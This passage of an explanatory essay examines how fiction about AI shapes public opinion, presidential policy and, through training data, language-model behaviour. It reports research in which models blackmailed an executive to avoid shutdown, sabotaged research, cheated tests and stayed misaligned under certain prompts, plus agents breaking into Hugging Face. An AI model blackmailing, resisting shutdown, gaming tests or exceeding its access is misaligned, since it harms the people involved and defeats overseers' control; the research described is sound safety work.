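In one contrary result from the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

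This is good evidence against the idea that new worries make people less concerned about old ones. However, the critics' concern is partly about institutions, which the experiments do not cover. A person can consider both dangers serious, but a parliamentary committee with limited time may have to choose between discussing superintelligence and biased hiring software. The participants also read headlines, which may affect people differently from a novel or film.

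In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which kind would get people to act. Their employers include an advocacy foundation and a campaign agency. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, find rapid growth hard to imagine and see no connection to their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms worry people more. It also suggests that a film about the end of the world could convince its audience of the danger and still leave them not knowing what to do about it.

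### The poll of September 2026

In a *Politico* poll published in September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% called the outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. When asked what to do, 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it.

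The Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described people who saw a moderate risk as afraid. The wording of the question matters a great deal. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though people worried much more about others using AI to do harm. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters, surveyed around the start of June, said AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct. That survey came before the summer's break-ins, so events as well as wording may explain the gap. Just 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain's title goes too far, since a person can care about extinction and still put the cost of food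 and health care first.

None of these figures can show whether films are responsible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of adults have seen a film about a hostile AI, that 66% of those people see the risk, and that 51% of everyone else does. The overall figure is then

0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 51% = 63%

If the films caused the whole difference between the two groups, they raised the national figure by 12 points, from 51% to 63%. But people who like thinking about technology may both watch more of these films and worry more about AI. The films may then have had no effect, and the poll results would be the same. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to choose at random who watches a film, then question everyone again some weeks later.

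According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Both groups had been able to watch *The Terminator* for decades, so the film alone cannot explain why only one of them changed. Politics and news are more likely causes. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development by the time of the *Politico* poll, while Trump had played down the danger. Films could still have made such warnings easier to believe, an effect that no opinion poll would detect.

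### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

*WarGames* (1983) is the best-documented case of a film affecting American computer policy. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer cannot tell the game from reality and tries to launch real missiles.

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on its opening weekend in June 1983. Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory* (2016), describes what happened next. A few days later, at a White House meeting on nuclear arms, Reagan recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's computers like that. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984, Reagan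 signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading part in it.

On this account, the film led to the question, which led to an official inquiry. Most accounts of fiction influencing policy lack such a clear sequence of events, although Kaplan published this one more than thirty years later. It is harder to show that the directive would not have been issued without the film, because officials had other reasons to act. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that connecting computers to networks would expose military secrets, and the Defense Department had set up a centre for computer security in 1981. During the summer of 1983, news also broke that a group of young people from Milwaukee had got into computers at several institutions, including the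 nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The film probably made the president take an interest sooner than he would have otherwise.

The film was also well informed, because its screenwriters had asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. Reagan thus received from Hollywood a warning that Ware, one of the government's own advisers, had been giving for sixteen years. This case supports using fiction to convey warnings, but the warning was right because of Ware's expertise, and Vessey checked it before anyone drafted a policy.

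Reagan's 1984 computer security directive, NSDD-145, addressed intruders and leaks, but not the other half of the plot of *WarGames*, in which a machine mistakes a simulation for reality. In 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which limited the NSA's role in protecting civilian systems. Reagan's interest in the film may have hastened the directive, but arguments over secrecy and civilian control did more to shape the eventual policy.

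### *Mission: Impossible* and the order of 2023

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". Many people retold this as a story of a Tom Cruise film leading to AI regulation.

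Reed left open the possibility that Biden was worried about AI before he saw the film. He also described other things that had impressed the president, including fake images of Biden and his dog and software that could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The dates also make it unlikely that the film prompted the order. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. On 21 July, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, the administration announced that it was already developing an executive order. It had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Biden had met AI experts in San Francisco in June 2023.

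The text of the order offers little more support. It required companies to report on the training and safety tests of their largest models, and also covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and visas for skilled workers. Its definition of a dangerous model does recall the Entity, since it includes models that could evade human control through deception. But alignment researchers had been writing about that possibility for years, so the film is not needed to explain it. Showing that the film mattered would require finding a provision that officials added or strengthened after Biden watched it, and Reed's account contains none. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

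Both anecdotes also suffer from selection. Presidents watch many films, and the Reagans saw hundreds at Camp David. Some films will come shortly before a related decision by coincidence, and people don't tell stories about the ones that changed nothing. Vessey's inquiry makes coincidence a poor explanation for *WarGames*, but there is no similar link for *Mission: Impossible*.

### How shared pictures of the future may guide governments

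Scholars of AI narratives usually study how ideas that recur across many stories may gradually come to seem like common sense to officials. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge, drew on 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. Machines could let us live far longer, but we might stop being human. They could free us from work but make us useless. They could satisfy our desires so well that we lose interest in one another. They could give us power over our enemies but then turn on us.

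This scheme describes what the works contain but reveals little about what audiences take from them. Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan therefore presented the eight ideas to 1,078 people in Britain. Only the ideas of an easier life and a longer one produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots, which seems to reflect the influence of films, though news stories about AI often carry pictures of robots too. The survey measured how people react to these ideas in a questionnaire, but not where they first encountered them.

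*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, argues that popular portrayals of AI in the English-speaking world dwell too much on humanoid machines and on extreme hopes and fears, and that this could misdirect public debate, research funding and regulation. Cave and Dihal helped to write the report, which grew out of a series of workshops. Its warnings are reasonable and come from informed people, but the workshops did not measure any of these effects.

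*The Stories We Govern By* uses the concept of the *sociotechnical imaginary*, the science and law scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a vision of a desirable future that a society shares, its institutions support and its people act out in public. The paper compares three texts: a statement of the AI problem by MIRI, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks more technology can solve every material problem; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The paper argues that all three camps treat the future of technology as largely fixed, which narrows the range of policies that governments consider.

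A close reading can establish what each text assumes and whom it leaves out. It shows, for example, that Andreessen dismisses cautious people by associating them with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. But the charge that all three camps are fatalistic fits badly with the paper's own evidence. MIRI calls for an international halt, which would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable, and DAIR says that AI can be reshaped or rejected. One text per camp is also little evidence for a claim about what governments will consider. The paper's main claim is only that these narratives have the potential to enter policy, though it does say that critical scholarship like DAIR's has informed the EU's AI Act.

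The paper also cites research on documents closer to government. One study found that AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, although the countries' plans differed. Another analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found competing pictures of what AI is and how far the law can direct it. Both show that officials and lobbyists use such pictures, but not whether the pictures shaped policy or were used to justify it afterwards. A government that has already decided to spend billions on AI has good reason to describe it as inevitable. Similarly, the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots may have mentioned the golem only as decoration for a decision already made.

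In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) asserts that narratives affect how people design, use and regulate AI, but he deliberately leaves fiction mostly aside. He suggests in passing that people keep discussing AGI partly because companies profit from the idea and partly because such machines are prominent in films. This is plausible but hard to test, because progress in AI could also explain the continued discussion.

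Fiction may also affect policy by making a danger easier to dismiss. In 2009, a panel of the main American association for AI research considered whether people could lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes its conclusion that the experts were sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". They doubted both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The wording groups Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with fiction. Perhaps that association made the panel less willing to take the argument seriously, or perhaps its members found the AI of 2009 unimpressive and would have reached the same conclusion without the influence of fiction.

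## When AI models learn from stories about AI

Stories may affect AI models as well as voters and presidents. Developers train language models on text that includes summaries and reviews of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, along with decades of argument about whether it could come true.

### How a model comes to play an assistant

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. To do this well, it has to learn how different people and characters talk and behave, because a sermon continues differently from a ransom note. In *post-training*, developers use sample conversations and rewards to make it respond as a helpful assistant. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* argues that the model is still simulating a character after post-training, but always the same one.

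Anthropic holds a similar view, which it calls the persona selection model, that the assistant is a character whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed the AI researcher Owain Evans, gives an example of how readily a model can take on a character. After training on data that contained harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's tastes, such as his favourite soup and composer, the model began to identify as him.

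If hints that small can give a model an identity, telling it that it is an AI might do so too. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* warns that being an AI currently comes with "concerning baggage", and gives HAL and the Terminator as examples.

### Turner's hypothesis and *the void*

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (March 2025), Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner warned that AI models may behave badly partly because their training text describes AIs as behaving badly. This hypothesis is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. The text need not be fiction; Turner's example is a blog post predicting that powerful models will probably have bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale before a large company tried them. He has since told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science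 fiction could be a problem*, that the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical".

*The void* (2025), a 17,000-word essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, examines the AI assistant as a character. It argues that developers want the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, but that this leaves out most of what would make up a person. The model has to fill the gap with whatever else it has learned about AIs, including researchers' published fears and their accounts of tests in which they deceived models. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, took the essay's complaint to be that AI developers have placed themselves in a story that ends with the AI turning against humanity. One reader thought the gap was less strange than the essay suggests, because people also start with a vague idea of who they are and work out the rest. Another thought it was less serious, because companies now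 write detailed descriptions of how their models should behave.

If the hypothesis is right, a story can help cause what it describes without being evidence for it. A baseless rumour that a bank is about to fail can make the bank fail if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money, but the failure doesn't show that whoever started the rumour knew anything about the bank. Similarly, a killer-robot film and each of its imitations might make a later model slightly more dangerous, even if the film gives its viewers no evidence about AI.

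### Varying what a model learns about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They trained four models on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words) each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. One model got ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with unflattering text about other intelligent nonhumans, including characters like HAL. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots, in which AIs faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted. The invented documents made up roughly 1% of the training text.

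The researchers then asked each model, as "an AI assistant", to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered the situations in the first column of results below, but not those in the second.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
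|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model that guessed at random would choose badly half the time, so 51% could mean either that the trained model had become worse or that it was only more confused. The trained model had seen an average of 2,780 documents about each situation in the first column, and still did not reliably make the same choices as the AIs in those documents.

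Removing text about AI made a bigger difference than adding bad examples, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI affects models. But the filter used to remove this text flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data, including news and technical papers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing fiction.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which used about two million sample conversations and then taught them to prefer better answers. When a prompt also asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. But the model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. When they added the bad examples only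 near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training.

They also tried longer fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to contain a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked far less well than the short documents used at the same stage, even though they contained more text (about 880 million tokens, compared with roughly 500 million). This is probably partly because most of the text in a novel is plot and scenery, and partly because the short documents closely resembled the test. On this evidence, a film synopsis with a plain account of what the computer did and why might influence a model more than a whole novel about it.

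### Training Claude on stories about good AIs

Anthropic had more success with fiction. In one of its tests, a model working for an invented company learns from emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models often threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, because a different name would make the model rely less on the character its developers had trained and more on what it had learned about AIs in general.

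The researchers therefore had a model write stories about AIs that act as Anthropic's constitution for Claude recommends. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's reasons and how it stayed calm or set limits. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on 14 million tokens of them, followed by general conversations, significantly reduced misconduct. In a larger experiment, they combined stories with documents about the constitution, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers gave their fictional AIs good "mental health", but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

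Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit would last by giving several versions of a smaller model further training with rewards. The versions that had trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo the benefit.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported the work as a finding about the cause of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour, but they never tested this by training a model without science fiction. The success of the new stories doesn't prove it either, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Training a model on conversations in which it advised *users* about ethical dilemmas, with no fiction, worked at least as well. Just 3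 million tokens of these conversations reduced average misconduct in three tests from 22% to about 1%.

### How much survives later training

The closest attempt to repeat the pretraining study on a stronger model had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, another on as many about bad ones, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason and write code through rewards, with no safety training.

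On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as the hypothesis predicts, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly made no consistent difference. The copy trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail, but the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither, perhaps because any text about AI misconduct helps a model recognise it. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores were about the same. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training.

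Several other results suggest that documents help most in combination with later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same final training. The models could still end up with different values. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also describes training a model, Gemini 3 Flash, on documents first, but credits the sample conversations that followed with making the traits robust.

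Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had expected post-training to overwhelm the influence of stories. In reply to nostalgebraist, he imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of misbehaving AIs might raise the odds of the bad character by a couple of bits, or a factor of four. Post-training shifts the odds far more in the other direction. Even 20 bits would cut them by a factor of about a million, so the bad character would remain very unlikely despite the fourfold increase.

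A reader in the discussion of *the void* pointed out that a model could play more than two characters. Some behave well throughout training and badly elsewhere, so post-training cannot distinguish them from the good character. If such a character began with a 1% chance, multiplying its odds by four would raise this to almost 4%, and more of the same training would not lower it.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that something like this can happen, though the cause was not a story. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which it passed the standard test, giving harmful answers only 0.1% of the time. But the harmful answers returned on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding task.

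### Rewards, pressure and staged tests

Some misconduct may arise because training rewards it. A model that gets full marks for fooling a program's tests learns to fool tests, whatever it has learned from stories about HAL. Geodesic Research, the group behind the pretraining study, now thinks that long training with rewards is a likely cause of failures in the most advanced models, and that better pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution". Rewards also explain the break-ins of 2026 better than the stories do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a scorer worked, a goal more natural for a system trained on scores than for a film villain.

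The pressure of the task might also be enough to explain the blackmail. The test gives the model a goal, a threat to that goal and a secret it can use as leverage, and the same combination would tempt some people. Or the test may look so staged that the model plays along, in which case its behaviour shows little about what it would do in a real office.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came mostly from gaps in safety training, not from rewards. Their evidence was that misconduct kept falling as their models trained with rewards. This is weak support, because they used only the tasks that reward harmless behaviour and left out the coding and problem-solving tasks that are more likely to reward cheating.

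Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If pressure is the cause, removing the threat of shutdown should stop most of the blackmail. If the model is following a genre, it should misbehave less when the same temptation appears in dull paperwork than when it appears in a scenario that reads like a thriller. Rewards are the cause if misconduct grows during training with rewards, even in a model that has never seen a story about a bad AI. If stories matter, removing them from the training data while keeping everything else the same should reduce misconduct, and the reduction should last through later training.

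Stories and rewards may also work together. The numbers in this table are invented to show how an experiment could reveal it.

| Rate of misconduct | Training never rewards cheating | Training sometimes rewards cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about bad AIs removed | 2% | 10% |
| Stories about bad AIs left in | 4% | 40% |

Here stories alone add 2 percentage points and rewards alone add 8, but the two together add 38. The model learns to cheat from the rewards, and it learns from the stories that an AI that cheats is probably the kind that also lies and sabotages.

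There is some evidence that the documents a model is trained on can affect how it behaves. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in many other ways. The wider misconduct disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad. Explicitly asking the model to cheat during training also helped. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar interaction between pretraining and later training in a much simpler artificial system. When pretraining included more bad examples, the effects of later training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour spread further on the harder of two tasks, rising from about 0.20 to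 0.37 of the effect where the training took place.

Good examples don't reliably prevent this kind of spread. O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, reports that their documents gave the models no protection when the team later trained them on risky advice.

### Filtering the stories

Filtering is appealing because only developers would have to act. They could leave stories and forecasts about hostile AI out of the training data while people kept writing them. The pretraining study gives filtering some support, since the model trained on filtered data made bad choices less often than the ordinary one.

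Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected in a reply to *the void* that an alignment method is too brittle to rely on if it fails once a model hears about misalignment. Any user can mention *The Terminator*, and an AI that searches the web will find it. Janus also thought that suppressing an influence after pretraining could be worse than leaving it alone. Suppose models tend to imitate Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, and developers penalise every mention of it. The models may learn to hide what they know instead of forgetting it, and later models may learn from their example. Janus would prefer a model that can discuss Sydney and explain why its own behaviour is different.

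Tice and colleagues also found that adding good examples worked much better than filtering alone. Their good examples often showed an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it, and a filter might have removed those examples. They still see a use for filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. That seems sensible, because such text would help a badly behaved model even if it didn't cause the bad behavior.

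### Writing better ones

In the pretraining study, adding good examples only in the last 1% of the models' initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were added throughout. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, which a company competing for customers might not accept. A contributor to the discussion of *the void* would go further and change the assistant's character, for example by no longer teaching it to think of itself as a mere predictor of text.

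*Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that a very capable model might recognise these documents as fabrications and come to distrust the people who wrote them. A commenter on the essay answered that, for this to happen, the model would have to either understand its situation during pretraining, which seems unlikely, or remember the documents in detail later. Openly fictional stories, like Anthropic's, should also carry less risk than fake news reports because they don't deceive anyone.

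Marks raised a more practical problem. If developers keep accidentally rewarding bad behaviour, the model will learn that it is not the good AI in the stories. One response is to plan for this by trying to confine whatever bad behaviour the model learns to a specially marked "quarantine" mode. Young describes an experiment with this approach on a 120-billion-parameter model, using documents which say that AIs can misbehave in that mode but behave well outside it.

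### Carrying on as before

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* explains why AI Futures Project keeps publishing scenarios like *AI 2027* despite the concern that they could be harmful. The group thinks post-training matters far more than pretraining. For example, Claude shares Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, although most internet text doesn't express that interest and most fictional robots don't have it. The paper also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on fake reports that Claude cheats. The model did cheat more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

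Their other main reason is that any one story is "a drop in the ocean". The bad examples in the pretraining study support this. The study added 5 billion tokens of them in the main stage of pretraining, enough to fill about 38,000 novels of 100,000 words (at about four tokens for every three words), and they raised bad choices by only six percentage points. But timing can matter more than quantity. Anthropic's first set of stories would fill only about a hundred such novels and had a clear effect, probably because the model trained on them in concentrated form after pretraining. A model would train on a scenario from the open web in this way only if a developer chose to do it.

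AI Futures Project accepts one exception, which is that a future AI might recognise itself in a scenario that turned out to be eerily accurate. But the group argues that if a superintelligence's behaviour ever depends on such details, its developers have already failed. It compares this to locking ourselves in a self-driving car that takes its destination from everything humans have written, then begging everyone not to mention Death Valley.

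Researchers cannot prevent failures that nobody is allowed to describe, which is a good reason to keep discussing the risk, but not a reason for developers to train on everything people write. A reader of Turner's essay suggested that websites hosting these discussions try to block the programs that collect training data. No method of blocking them is foolproof, but trying would not inconvenience human readers.
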